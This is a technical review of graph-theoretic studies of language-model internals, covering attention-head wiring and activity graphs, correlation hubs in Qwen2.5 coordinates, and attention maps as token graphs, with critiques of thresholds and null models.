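Yamagiwa and colleagues compare the subspaces that attention heads read from and write to, ignoring the strengths of the directions within them. In GPT-2 Small, each subspace has 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Their measure, the projection kernel, scores the overlap between two subspaces from 0 to 64. By their formula, two random subspaces would score 5.3 ± 0.1. They tested how well the highest-ranked pairs picked out 36 heads with known roles. The projection kernel scored 0.395 on average and the composition score 0.265, compared with about 0.25 for a random ranking. However, many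 of the 36 heads are in late layers, so a measure that just gave late layers higher scores would also have done well.

L4H7, a head in the fifth layer, stands out as a hub in a drawing of the strongest overlaps. It reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that many later heads read from. It is an identity head, which means that each position attends almost entirely to itself. Such a head reads from the stream and writes back to it at the same position, so it does not spread information through the text. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the stream would carry much of this information forward anyway. Nobody has yet shown that L4H7 does anything like the broadcasting Shanahan had in mind.

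### Correlated output

Li and colleagues build their activity graph by running text through the model and recording the length of each head's output vector at every token. The edge between two heads is the correlation of these lengths, computed over 100,000 tokens for GPT-2 Small and about 50,000 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The length of a head's output roughly indicates whether the head is active. Heads often attend to a default token when no other token is relevant, and Elhage and colleagues note that the value vectors at such tokens are small. Two heads that are active on the same tokens will therefore have correlated output lengths. Length doesn't depend on the direction of the output, so two heads would correlate perfectly even if one always wrote the exact opposite of the other, cancelling its output.

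Heads can also correlate because they all read the same residual stream. The study's main version of the graph therefore removes the part of each head's output that the size of the stream predicts. For example, if two heads each have a correlation of 0.6 with the size of the stream and nothing else in common, their correlation is 0.36 before the correction and 0 after it.

The correction is unlikely to remove all of the shared input. In the published formula, the stream has the layer index 0, which suggests that Li and colleagues used its size before any head had written to it. The correction would then miss what earlier layers add to the input shared by all heads in a later layer. Even using the stream's size at that later layer would reduce hundreds of dimensions to a single number. After the correction, they still find strong correlations within layers, which they attribute to the shared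 stream.

### What the communities recover

Llama-3.1-8B's built-in grouping of attention heads can be used to test both graphs. Each layer has 32 heads in eight groups of four, and the heads in a group share their key and value weights but have their own query and output weights. The average absolute correlation between two heads in the same layer was 0.360 within a group and 0.176 between groups. A standard search for communities placed, on average, 79.5% of a group's heads in the same community, compared with 68.5% when the researchers shuffled the heads within each layer.

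This is good evidence that the activity graph can detect a real feature of a model. However, the designers of Llama put this feature there, so modules in the graph may reflect a model's design rather than what it learned in training.

The weight graph separates the groups least clearly for query composition, in which an earlier head's output enters through the query matrix, the only input matrix that each head has to itself. For two heads in the same layer, the lists of incoming query edges had a cosine similarity of 0.981 if the heads were in the same group and 0.958 if they were not, so any two heads in a layer receive nearly the same pattern of edges. This would be expected if an edge's weight depended mostly on the size of the sending head, although lists of positive numbers tend to have high cosine similarities anyway.

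For GPT-2 Small, Li and colleagues compared the communities with a circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified in 2023 by intervening in the model. When a sentence names two people and then repeats one of the names, the circuit's 26 heads complete it with the other name. The heads belong to seven classes, such as induction heads and "name movers", which copy the correct name to the end. Li and colleagues measured agreement using normalised mutual information, which is 0 if knowing a head's community doesn't help predict its class and 1 if each determines the other. The communities scored 0.41 with raw correlations and 0.37 with corrected ones, while an untrained copy of the model scored 0.05.

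The untrained copy understates the score expected by chance. Shuffling the class labels among the 26 heads gave an average score of about 0.17, because a few heads spread over several communities will always match the classes to some extent. The real scores are still clearly higher, with p-values of 0.0003 and 0.002.

Depth could account for the rest. The circuit works in stages, so most of its classes occupy only a few neighbouring layers, and all 13 name movers (including their backups and two that have the opposite effect) are in the last three. The paper does not report how well depth alone would score, but this can be calculated from the published list of heads. Splitting the model into layers 1–6 and layers 7–12 gives a score of 0.43, slightly above the best result for the communities, and splitting it into four equal bands of layers gives 0.66. The communities may reflect more than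 depth, but these scores do not show that they do.

A better test would shuffle the class labels only among heads in the same layer. Only the last three layers contain more than one class, and their 13 heads allow 540 distinct arrangements, enough for a p-value as low as about 0.002. The test would show whether the communities separate name movers from their backups, which depth alone cannot do.

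### Where wiring and activity agree

The two graphs show near-zero agreement over all pairs of heads, but the agreement varies somewhat with depth. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation between edge weights and activity is 0.20 in both the middle and the last third of the layers. In Pythia-160M, it is 0.40 in the first third and −0.07 in the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, it falls from 0.17 in the first third to 0.10 in the middle and 0.01 in the last.

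GPT-2 and Pythia have the same number of layers and heads, so the difference between them must come mostly from training, although they also encode token positions differently. Even at the highest value, 0.40, the weight graph accounts for only 16% of the variation in the activity graph.

Head size could explain part of the disagreement. The edges are not normalised, so differences in size between layers could hide agreement within each part of the model. Repeating the comparison with composition scores would show whether they do. For now, it would be wrong to conclude that a transformer's wiring has little to do with its activity.

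### Layer order favours the middle

A head can send information only to later layers. In GPT-2 Small, each head can therefore share an edge with any of the 132 heads outside its own layer. If every permitted edge is present, all heads have a degree of 132 and the graph has no hubs. Every permitted pair also has a direct link, so no head lies on a shortest path between two others, and every head has a betweenness of 0.

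Dropping edges, even at random, changes this. Counting layers from 1, a head in layer 6 has 60 earlier heads and 72 later ones, so it could connect 60 × 72 = 4,320 pairs. A head in layer 1 has no earlier heads, so it cannot connect any. The table gives the approximate average betweenness when each permitted edge has a 30% chance of being kept. These figures are a worked illustration, not a published result.

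| Layer | Earlier heads | Later heads | Pairs a head could connect | Betweenness after random thinning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 132 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 120 | 1,440 | 22 |
| 4 | 36 | 96 | 3,456 | 49 |
| 6 | 60 | 72 | 4,320 | 58 |
| 12 | 132 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heads with the highest betweenness would mostly be in the middle layers, where one would expect an integrating core. The criterion used for the pigeon, a high in-degree together with a high out-degree, is also biased toward the middle layers. After thinning, a head in layer 6 has about 18 incoming and 22 outgoing edges, while a head in layer 2 has about 4 and 36. Total degree does not have this bias because it averages about 40 in every layer.

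Treating the edges as two-way would make all layers equivalent under random thinning, but many shortest paths would then run backwards through the model.

Yamagiwa and colleagues' search for hubs illustrates the problem. They score heads as "inlets" by their greatest overlaps with earlier heads and as "outlets" by their greatest overlaps with later ones. The top inlets tend to be in middle and late layers, and the top outlets in early and middle layers, much as layer order alone would predict. They acknowledge that their scores do not correct for this. They considered dividing by the number of possible partners but decided against it because it inflated the scores of early heads.

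The size of the heads' weight matrices also biases the graph. In GPT-2 Small, the norm of W_OV gradually rises with depth, while the norm of W_QK is large in the first layer and then falls. A threshold on raw value edges would therefore tend to keep edges between late heads, because both heads have a large W_OV. The resulting graph would look as if it had a rich club near the end of the model.

### A null model with layers and sizes

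A suitable null model should keep each head in its layer and preserve its weight norms, but remove any special alignment between heads. One can do this by applying an independent random rotation of the residual stream to each head. This also preserves the relation between what the head reads and what it writes, but its directions then match those of other heads only by chance.

The expected edges follow from a short calculation. If M and N are two fixed matrices and R is a random rotation in d dimensions, then on average

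$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M R N\rVert_F^2 = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2\,\lVert N\rVert_F^2}{d}$$

because the rotation is equally likely to point N in any direction. The three links from A to B therefore add up to approximately

$$SC_{\text{null}} \approx \frac{\lVert W_{OV}^A\rVert_F\left(2\lVert W_{QK}^B\rVert_F + \lVert W_{OV}^B\rVert_F\right)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Suppose W_OV has a norm of 10 for both heads and B's W_QK has a norm of 20. In GPT-2 Small, the expected edge is then 10 × 50 / 27.7, or about 18. The heads' norms alone would explain a measured edge of 18, but an edge of 36 would be twice as strong as expected. Elhage and colleagues make the same correction one edge at a time by subtracting a random baseline.

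To identify hubs, one would build many such randomised models, apply the same threshold to each, and compare each head's betweenness with that of its own randomised versions. A head in layer 6 would count as a hub only if its betweenness exceeded what would be expected from its size and layer alone.

Nearly every head might still seem unusually well connected compared with this null model, because trained heads do not use all directions of the stream equally. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the overlaps for all 16 pairings of the four types of weights with those of random subspaces, and even the pairing closest to random did not quite match. One could instead shuffle the model's own query–key matrices among the heads of each layer and leave the value–output matrices in place. Each head would keep its output weights but receive the incoming query and key edges of another head in the layer.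 This would test whether the same heads have both strong input and strong output more often than expected by chance.

An unweighted graph needs a null model that preserves degrees and layer order. *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2009) describes one for networks whose nodes have a fixed order, such as papers that can cite only earlier papers. The method cuts every edge in half, goes through the nodes in order, and joins each node's loose ends to randomly chosen free ends at earlier nodes. For a transformer, one would process a whole layer before making its outgoing ends available, so that heads in the same layer cannot connect. The method sometimes links a pair twice, which is negligible in large sparse networks but would be noticeable with 144 heads. Edge swapping avoids this if one rejects any swap that would create a duplicate or a backward edge.

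The properties that a null model preserves can change the conclusion. *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks* (Goñi, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues, 2010) compared four ways of randomising networks without loops. Whether nodes of similar degree seemed unusually likely to connect depended on which properties the method kept, and when it kept the direction of the links, the real networks looked close to random. A rich club is also a pattern of links between nodes of similar degree, so a rich club of attention heads should at least still stand out against a null model that preserves layer order.

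### The study's four null models

None of the four null models in *Transformer Connectomics* combines layer order with head size, and each suits a different question.

Phase randomisation can show only that two heads are not independent, which is to be expected of heads that read the same stream. With 100,000 tokens, chance correlations between unrelated, irregular signals are around 0.003, so almost any real correlation would pass the test.

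To build a null model for modularity, Li and colleagues swap edges in the graph of positive correlations while preserving each head's degree. As in other correlation networks, this is likely to leave the randomised graphs with too little clustering. The swaps also remove the strong correlations within layers, so the real graph could be more modular than the null model just because each layer is a module.

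The circuit test shuffles class labels among the 26 heads without regard to depth, which is why it cannot separate function from layer.

Li and colleagues permute the head indices within each layer of the weight graph and recompute the edges. If all four of a head's matrices move together, as this description suggests, the permutation only renames the nodes. For example, two heads with strengths of 9 and 3 would then have strengths of 3 and 9, but the graph as a whole would keep the same strengths, shortest paths, modules and rich club. All 10,000 permuted graphs would contain the same hubs as the original, so a test for hubs would always return a p-value of 1.

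Permuting head labels is useful when the labels carry information. In Llama, a head's index determines its group, so permuting labels within a layer can test whether heads in the same group have similar edges. One could also permute labels in only the weight graph to test whether it and the activity graph agree on particular pairs of heads beyond what their layers predict. But permuting labels cannot show that a head is more central than expected.

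### Efficient graphs and modular graphs

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) measures whole graphs of heads instead of looking for individual hubs. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same method to mathematical reasoning.

Both studies record the length of each head's output vector while the model generates text, and measure how well the current values for two heads predict their next values. Redundant information is available from either head alone, while synergistic information is available only from the two together. This gives two graphs of the same heads, one weighted by synergy and one by redundancy. In both studies, the synergy graph generally has higher global efficiency and the redundancy graph is more modular, a pattern that Urbina-Rodriguez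 and colleagues compare to findings in the human brain.

Global efficiency is the average of 1/d over all pairs of nodes, where d is the length of the shortest path and strong edges count as short. If the length of an edge is one divided by its weight, doubling all the weights doubles the efficiency but leaves the modularity unchanged. One graph may therefore be more efficient than another only because its weights are larger. A graph in which all pairs have the same weight is also efficient and has no modules, but it has no hubs either. So the combination that both studies report could occur with or without a connective core. Zhang and colleagues treat these measures as auxiliary because their values depend on how one constructs the graph.

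Another problem with the synergy edges is that the formulas Zhang and colleagues publish can give two completely unrelated heads a strong one. Suppose one head's current output provides an amount of information a about its own next output, the other provides a larger amount b about its own, and neither provides any about the other. The redundancy edge is then 0, as it should be, but the synergy edge is 2a. This happens because the method treats the smaller amount, a, as shared whenever both heads predict something about the pair, even if they predict different things. It makes this mistake once for the current values and once for the next ones, and each time the synergy term rises by a to compensate.

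A calculation for unrelated heads with normally distributed outputs shows how this could affect a graph. Successive outputs have a correlation of 0.8 in a few steady heads and 0.3 in the others. Edges between steady heads have a weight of 1.02, and all other edges have a weight of 0.09. Any threshold between those values leaves the steady heads fully connected to each other and the others with no edges. The steady heads would look like a core, although no head influences another.

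Neither study shows that its synergy graphs arise in this way, and both have evidence that the scores identify something important. Disabling the heads with the most synergy relative to redundancy did more damage than disabling random ones. In Pythia-1B, such heads were not concentrated in the middle layers at the start of training but gradually became so. But a head whose output is steady could matter to the model without combining information with other heads. Randomly shifting each head's activity in time, as in the brain-scan study, would help distinguish the two explanations because it would leave each head as steady as before.

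## Correlated neuron activations: the hub neurons of Qwen2.5

Zheng and colleagues build correlation graphs whose nodes are individual coordinates of the residual stream, which are much smaller units than attention heads. The hubs are nearly the same for every text, and removing them makes the model fail. Both results are consistent with a connective core, but also with a few coordinates that have very large, nearly constant values.

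### Predicting perplexity from a graph

Each graph covers one layer, usually the middle one, so it has 768 nodes for GPT-2, 896 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 5,120 for Qwen2.5-14B. The edges are Pearson correlations over a single text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, so each text has its own graph. Each Qwen2.5-0.5B graph has 400,960 edges.

Zheng and colleagues then trained a graph neural network for each model to predict the perplexity of a text from its graph alone. They used about 8,000 to 9,000 graphs for training and about 2,000 others for testing. The networks explained 85% of the variation in perplexity for GPT-2 (an R² of 0.85) and 89% for Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. With only the strongest 1% of edges, about nine per node in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation between predicted and actual perplexity was still above 0.71, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.5.

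So the correlations contain a lot of information about the text, but it doesn't necessarily come from the graph's overall structure. In GPT-2, neither the graph's density nor its degree distribution was clearly related to perplexity. The probe learns a separate set of numbers for each node, so it can use a correlation between two particular coordinates, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. Renumbering the nodes would ruin the probe's predictions, even though it would leave every hub and module intact.

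Results from early in training also suggest that the graph is a fingerprint of the text. The probe made meaningful predictions for Pythia-160M after only 8 of more than 143,000 training steps, when the model's average perplexity was still about 43,000. The model had learned almost nothing by then, but its graph still depended on which tokens the text contained.

Even the length of the text could help the probe. Correlations between independent series have an average absolute value of about 0.8/√T, where T is the number of tokens, so chance gives 0.05 for 256 tokens and 0.025 for 1,024. Longer texts also tend to have lower perplexity, because the model has more context for its later predictions. Using texts of equal length would prevent this.

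### The hubs and the damage from removing them

The 2025 version of the paper defines a node's degree as the sum of its absolute correlations, also called its strength. The January 2026 revision, which reports the main hub experiments, does not define degree. If degree there means the number of edges left after thresholding, the differences between nodes could look much larger, as they do in thresholded random data.

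Of the 50 nodes with the highest degree, nearly 40 remained hubs in every sample. This is far more than expected by chance, since two random sets of 50 would share about three nodes even among only 896. The text describes the samples as web pages from OpenWebText, but the figure caption describes them as multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

Still, we should expect some stability, because the same weights process every text and most texts share the same common tokens. Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs of Qwen2.5-0.5B for each of ten exam subjects, and the averages for any two subjects had a correlation above 0.9. An untrained copy of the model also has fixed weights, so it might have stable hubs too. If nearly 40 of its top 50 nodes also persisted, the trained model's stability would not be evidence of anything it had learned.

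The researchers then set the top 1% of nodes to zero, which is nine coordinates in a model the size of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Across five models, this reduced accuracy on MMLU by 45.4% to 69.8%, while zeroing random nodes reduced it by less than 1%. They do not state whether these drops are in percentage points or relative to the original score.

The figures make more sense as relative drops. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. A relative drop of 45.4% to that level implies an original score of 45.8%, and a drop of 69.8% implies 82.8%. These are plausible scores for a small and a larger model. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 53.0% for Qwen3-0.6B and 82.1% for Qwen3-8B in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. The revised paper's pruning results for a 1.5B model also fit a relative drop to about 25%.

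If the drops were in percentage points, a model that started at 80% would end at about 10%, well below guessing. This is unlikely but possible, since the model could stop giving valid answers. If the drops are relative, the ablated models all end up guessing, and the larger drops show only that some models started with higher scores, not that they depend more on their hubs.

### A core made by one shared signal

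No weights connect two coordinates of the same layer. They correlate because earlier parts of the model write to both. For example, if an early neuron adds 2 to one coordinate and subtracts 1 from another whenever it is active, the two will tend to move in opposite directions, although neither affects the other. The graph's edges therefore don't represent communication within the layer, and the graph can't show communication between layers because it contains only one.

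A single shared signal can even produce something that looks like a connective core. Suppose each coordinate i has a correlation of λ with the signal and is otherwise independent. Then the correlation between two coordinates is

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i\lambda_j$$

In a hypothetical example with 100 coordinates, ten have a λ of 0.9 and 90 have a λ of 0.3. The table also gives the partial correlations.

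| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the ten | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| One of the ten and one of the 90 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Two of the 90 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the ten coordinates are linked to each other and to the other 90, which are linked only to the ten. The resulting graph has a density of 19%, and its ten hubs have 99 edges each and all the betweenness, even though there is no communication among the coordinates. Edge swapping cannot help, because no other arrangement of the edges has these degrees.

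Partial correlation nearly removes this core, so it would be a useful test of the hubs in Qwen2.5. A single text usually has too few tokens for it, but the total of about 7.9 million tokens collected for the Qwen2.5 models would be plenty if pooled. Hubs that kept strong links afterward would be harder to explain by one shared signal. The links would still not be channels, because the coordinates have no direct connections.

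### Could one token create the hubs?

The first token of the text is a likely source of such a signal. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values, called massive activations, at that token. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace them to a single early layer, where the MLP and the normalisation before it amplify the first token by a factor of hundreds. The residual stream then carries the values forward. In Qwen2.5-7B this amplification happens at layer 4, ten layers before the one used for that model's graph (layer 14 of 28).

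*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum activation of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Llama-3-8B reaches only 30 to 40 in its final layers. In models with large activations in the middle layers, one or two directions in those layers account for 50% to 90% of the variance.

Pearson correlation is very sensitive to such outliers. Suppose a coordinate's value at the first token is m standard deviations from its average at the other tokens, and its values at those tokens are unrelated to those of other coordinates. Over T tokens, the correlation between two such coordinates is again approximately λᵢλⱼ, with

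$$\lambda_i = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{T+m_i^2}}$$

In a 500-token text, m = 46 gives λ = 0.9 and m = 7 gives λ = 0.3. One unusual token could therefore produce the whole core in the illustration above, even if the coordinates were unrelated across the other 499 tokens.

This would also explain why the hubs are stable. Shi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on tasks from arithmetic to open-ended writing, with inputs of about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens. The massive activation always appeared at the same layer, and its direction hardly changed between inputs.

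This explanation of the hubs is untested, but one could easily test it by leaving out the first token, which the published formula for the correlations includes, and recomputing the graph. If the same coordinates remained hubs, massive activations at the first token could not be the main cause. A fuller test would also leave out other tokens with extreme activations, because massive activations sometimes occur at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

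### A vital constant

Removing a coordinate can ruin a model even if the coordinate carries no information about the text. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) replaced massive activations with either zero or their average value, calculated separately for the first token and for other tokens. These are some of the resulting perplexities on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

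| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |

LLaMA-2-7B depends on its massive activations, but it works equally well when a fixed number replaces them, so they act like a learned constant. A connective core, by contrast, has to carry different content at different times, so replacing its activity with an average should seriously impair the model.

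Zheng and colleagues set the hubs to zero, which cannot distinguish these two cases. Setting each hub to its average at the same token position would be a better test. Owen and colleagues did not study any Qwen model, and the effect of zeroing varied so much between models that one cannot assume Qwen2.5 behaves like LLaMA-2.

Work by Ji and colleagues also provides evidence against the idea that vital units are just constants. They looked for units that are strongly active in general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks, and called the smallest group whose removal disables the model its keystone neurons. Their units are the individual outputs of a model's weight matrices, so they differ from the coordinates in the correlation graphs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has only 90 keystone neurons. Setting them to zero reduced the MMLU score from 71.3% to zero, while removing 90 random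 units left it at 70.6%.

The score was also zero when Ji and colleagues replaced the activity of these units with its average over the response, so the model depends on how that activity varies from token to token. This does not contradict the result for LLaMA-2, because holding whole units constant at every generated token removes much more than correcting a few extreme values. Removing units with high norms did not cause a similar collapse, so a high norm alone doesn't explain why the keystone neurons matter. The hubs of Qwen2.5 could also carry varying information that the model depends on.

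But the keystone neurons show that stability and severe damage are not specific to hubs. Ji and colleagues ranked units by activity, without building a graph, and still found a tiny, vital set that changed little between prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, this set has 966 units, and the sets from different groups of prompts overlap by 91% on average.

Zheng and colleagues did compare hubs with highly active units in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an image-and-text model, on the task of counting objects in pictures. Removing the top 1% of nodes by activation reduced accuracy far more than removing random nodes, and removing the top 1% by degree reduced it even further. Degree therefore seems to identify something that activation misses.

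The hubs could still be the outliers. In the illustration with 500 tokens, a coordinate whose first value is 46 standard deviations out has a λ of 0.9 and is a strong hub. But that value adds only about 0.09 standard deviations to the coordinate's average magnitude, so the coordinate could easily rank low by average activation.

A norm-matched ablation would address this by pairing each hub with an ordinary coordinate of similar average size and extremes, then removing one or the other. The largest massive activations have no counterpart of similar size, so the comparison would have to exclude them. If removing the remaining hubs still did far more damage than removing their partners, the case for the graph would be much stronger.

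### A rotation that removes every edge

The correlations also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, because one can rotate the residual stream without changing what the model computes. For any collection of text, aligning the axes with the principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the activity varies, makes every correlation between coordinates exactly zero. The pooled graph then has no edges and no hubs. Graphs of single texts would still have some edges, because each text differs from the average.

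As with weight graphs, any evidence for a core should still hold after a change of axes, even though a hub on the original axes may be a real product of training. Training may make the original axes special. According to Shi and colleagues, the normalisation scales each coordinate separately, which helps to create massive activations, and these remain concentrated in a few coordinates.

One could test this by rotating Qwen2.5 at random, finding the hubs again, and setting the new top 1% to zero. A random rotation spreads a massive activation over all the coordinates, so zeroing 1% of them would on average remove only about 1% of its squared length. If the damage disappeared, the original result would have depended on a few important directions that happened to lie along the axes. One could study those directions by removing them directly in any basis, without looking for hubs.

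### Large modules and connector hubs

Even if the hubs passed all these tests, they could still rank highly because they belong to a large module. A node's strength in a correlation graph grows with the number of nodes correlated with it.

As a worked example, suppose 1,000 nodes are split into one module of 600 and four modules of 100. Nodes in the same module correlate at 0.5 and nodes in different modules at 0, except for one node in a small module that correlates at 0.2 with every other node.

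| Node | Approximate strength | Participation coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member of the large module | 300 | 0 |
| Ordinary member of a small module | 50 | 0 |
| The exception | 200 | 0.60 |

The exception is the only node with substantial links to all five modules, but it ranks below all 600 members of the largest module. Ablating the top 1% of nodes would remove ten ordinary members of that module and leave the exception in place. In a language model, the largest module might consist of coordinates that all react to the first token or to punctuation.

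Brain researchers distinguish provincial hubs from connector hubs by their participation coefficients. *Frequency-specific network topologies in the resting human brain* uses Guimerà and Amaral's cutoffs, which class a hub as provincial if its coefficient is at most 0.30 and as a connector if it is between 0.30 and 0.75. According to *Network targets for therapeutic brain stimulation*, damage to regions with high participation impairs the modular organisation of the human brain. One could therefore check whether removing Qwen2.5's hubs makes the modules in later layers less distinct.

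That would first require finding the modules, and Zheng and colleagues leave open whether their graphs have modules or a small-world layout. They do show that the graphs vary with subject matter. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average graphs for mathematics, physics and engineering had correlations above 0.98 with each other but below 0.95 with the average graph for law.

They also fixed individual coordinates at several values to see which answers changed. Fixing one coordinate in layer 12 changed 3.57 times as many answers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as in social science. They found this coordinate by searching through many, so the ratio probably overstates its specialisation. Testing it on new questions would give a fairer estimate.

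### Searching for functional modules

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, searched three Qwen2.5 models for modules of MLP neurons that span all layers. Their method sorts neurons and text samples at the same time, so that each module consists of a set of neurons and the samples on which those neurons are unusually active. It moves one neuron or sample at a time to wherever the score is highest, until no move improves it. The score for a division F is

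$$\mathcal{L}(F)=\xi(F)\,B(F)$$

Here ξ is the average activity of neurons on the samples in their own module, relative to each neuron's usual level, and B is higher when the modules are similar in size. For Qwen2.5-3B with five modules, the method scored 56.9, compared with 34.6 for the best of five standard clustering methods.

This division scores better on the researchers' own measure, but it isn't evidence that the model has five modules. They choose the number in advance, and the method would also return five for random data. Even a neuron with random activity will be slightly more active on some group of samples, and the method will assign it there.

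By a rough calculation, sorting random neurons in this way would give a ξ of about 0.08 for five modules and 0.26 for twenty, assuming 1,000 samples in equal groups. The actual values for Qwen2.5-1.5B are 0.47 and 1.05, which suggests real structure. However, the method also moves samples to fit the neurons, which would raise the random values somewhat. A proper comparison would shuffle each neuron's activity over the samples and repeat the whole search.

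The method is also poorly suited to finding a connective core. It assigns each neuron to exactly one module, so it cannot show that a neuron works with several. Yu and colleagues describe this as a simplification and suggest checking afterwards which other modules each neuron takes part in. The reward for equal sizes also penalises any division with a very small module, and a core should be small.

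A different way to build modules is to link parts of a model that matter for the same skills. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, did this for Llama 2 and two related models. They labelled the skills that various data sets require, measured which parts of the model each data set depends on by pruning, and then linked the parts through the skills they share. (They call the parts "modules" and the groups "communities".)

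Each group of parts had its own mix of skills, but the groups of skills did not match standard cognitive categories such as memory or language. Many parts had links to several groups, which could indicate connectors. However, linking parts through shared skills tends to produce this pattern even without connectors, because a skill that involves 30 parts creates 435 links among them. A null model should therefore shuffle the links between skills and parts before building the graph.

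Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the groups were useful for training. They fine-tuned the parts associated with a set of skills, a random set of parts of the same size, or the whole model. The parts associated with the skills changed the most, but fine-tuning them gave no clear gain in accuracy over fine-tuning the random ones, and fine-tuning the whole model worked best. So the groups do not seem to be self-contained units for learning a skill, although they could still process information in different ways.

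In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin look for small worlds and modules in two small Gemma 3 models. They use transcoders, networks that approximate an MLP using features that are active on only a few tokens. Each layer has 16,384 features, and the edges show which of them are active together over a million tokens. In both models, they report a small-world layout, modules, hubs, and differences between structure and activity, all at values similar to those for the cortex.

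Features are better nodes than coordinates in that the graph does not depend on the axes, because each feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream that rotates with the model. Deng and Jin also found that the coupling between layers changes with depth, through patterns they call directed, broadcast and focused. A broadcast pattern is closer to Shanahan's idea than a hub within a single layer is, but co-activation alone would not show that one feature influences another.

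Some features could be hubs only because they are common. In a million tokens, a feature active on 10% of tokens and another active on 1% would by chance be active together about 1,000 times, while two features each active on 0.1% would be active together about once. If the edges depend on such counts, the null model should preserve each feature's frequency. Randomly shifting each feature's activations in time, as in the brain-scan study, would do this, and any hubs left in the shifted data would be due to frequency.

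## Attention maps: tokens as nodes

Token positions have a channel between them, unlike coordinates of the residual stream, and a head's attention map shows how much each position draws on itself and the earlier ones. For a text of 100 tokens, the map is a table with 100 rows and 100 columns. Row 40 contains the weights that position 40 gives to positions 1 to 40, which add up to 1. The other 60 entries are zero because the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens.

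In this graph, the nodes are token positions and the edges are attention weights. Each edge points forward through the text, from the position that supplies information to the position that receives it. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the attention weights, so this graph avoids the problem of arbitrary axes that affects graphs whose nodes are single neurons.

Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so every position gives out the same total attention and only the total it receives can vary. The softmax, which turns a head's scores into weights, gives every permitted position a weight above zero. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that it therefore cannot fully disconnect any pair that the mask allows. Before thresholding, all 4,950 pairs of the 100 positions share an edge, and every node has a degree of 99.

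### A core made by the mask and the cut

Suppose, as a worked illustration, that a head spreads its attention evenly over all permitted positions. The first token gives a weight of 1 to itself, the second gives 1/2 to each of two positions, and the hundredth gives 0.01 to each of a hundred. Position j then receives a total of

$$s_j = \sum_{i=j}^{100} \frac{1}{i}$$

The total attention received is 5.19 for the first token, 0.71 for the fiftieth and 0.01 for the last. Although the head weights all available tokens equally, the first token receives about 500 times as much attention as the last because more positions can attend to it, and the earliest of those positions divide their attention among few tokens.

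A cut at 0.05 exaggerates this. Position 20 gives exactly 0.05 to each permitted position, so all its edges survive, while position 21 gives 0.048 and loses all of its edges. The first 20 tokens are all linked to each other, and the other 80 have no edges. Together, the mask and the cut produce a graph with a density of 3.8% and a perfect core.

Trying other thresholds does not reveal the artefact, because a cut at 0.1 still leaves a complete core of 10 tokens and a cut at 0.02 leaves one of 50. Edge swapping does not reveal it either, because no other graph has the same degrees and so the swaps cannot change the graph. Betweenness would reveal it, since it is zero for every node, but a researcher who looked only at degree and density would see the pattern expected of a connective core.

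A threshold also favours hubs when attention is uneven. Because each row sums to 1, a position can give a weight of 0.05 or more to at most 20 others, but any number of positions can give that much weight to the same token.

One remedy is to multiply each row by its number of permitted positions, so that a rescaled weight of 1 always means "as much as uniform attention would give". *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) recommends a normalisation of this kind for models with a causal mask. This rescaling removes the core from the example but introduces a smaller bias in the other direction. If the cut is five times the uniform level, no weight in the first four tokens' rows can reach it, because even an original weight of 1 is at most four times the uniform level in those rows.

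Another remedy is to shuffle the raw weights in each row among its permitted positions. This null model preserves the mask and how concentrated each token's attention is. On average, each token receives the same total attention as it would under uniform attention. If three weights in each row were above the threshold, or all the permitted weights in the first two rows, the first token would receive about 13 edges by chance, the fiftieth about 2 and the last 0.03.

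Trained models often exceed this null at the first token, which is then called an attention sink. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the first token from every later position and spreads the rest evenly, the first token receives about 62, twelve times the uniform value. So the mask alone does not explain a sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that sinks help a model avoid over-mixing, the blending of tokens' information through repeated attention. If this is right, attending to the sink limits how much the head copies, which is nearly the opposite of a broadcast.

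To find hubs that depend on a text's content, one could average the head's attention map over many unrelated texts of the same length, then look for tokens in the text that receive more attention than the average for their position. The average would include the sink and any preference for recent tokens.

### From one head to a whole model

A map from one head covers only a small part of the model. GPT-2 Small produces 144 maps for every text, and the simplest way to combine them is averaging. But if one of the 12 heads in a layer gives a token a weight of 0.6 and the other 11 give it 0, the layer's average is 0.05, and a threshold of 0.1 would remove that edge. Averaging also counts heads that write almost nothing into the residual stream the same as heads that write a lot.

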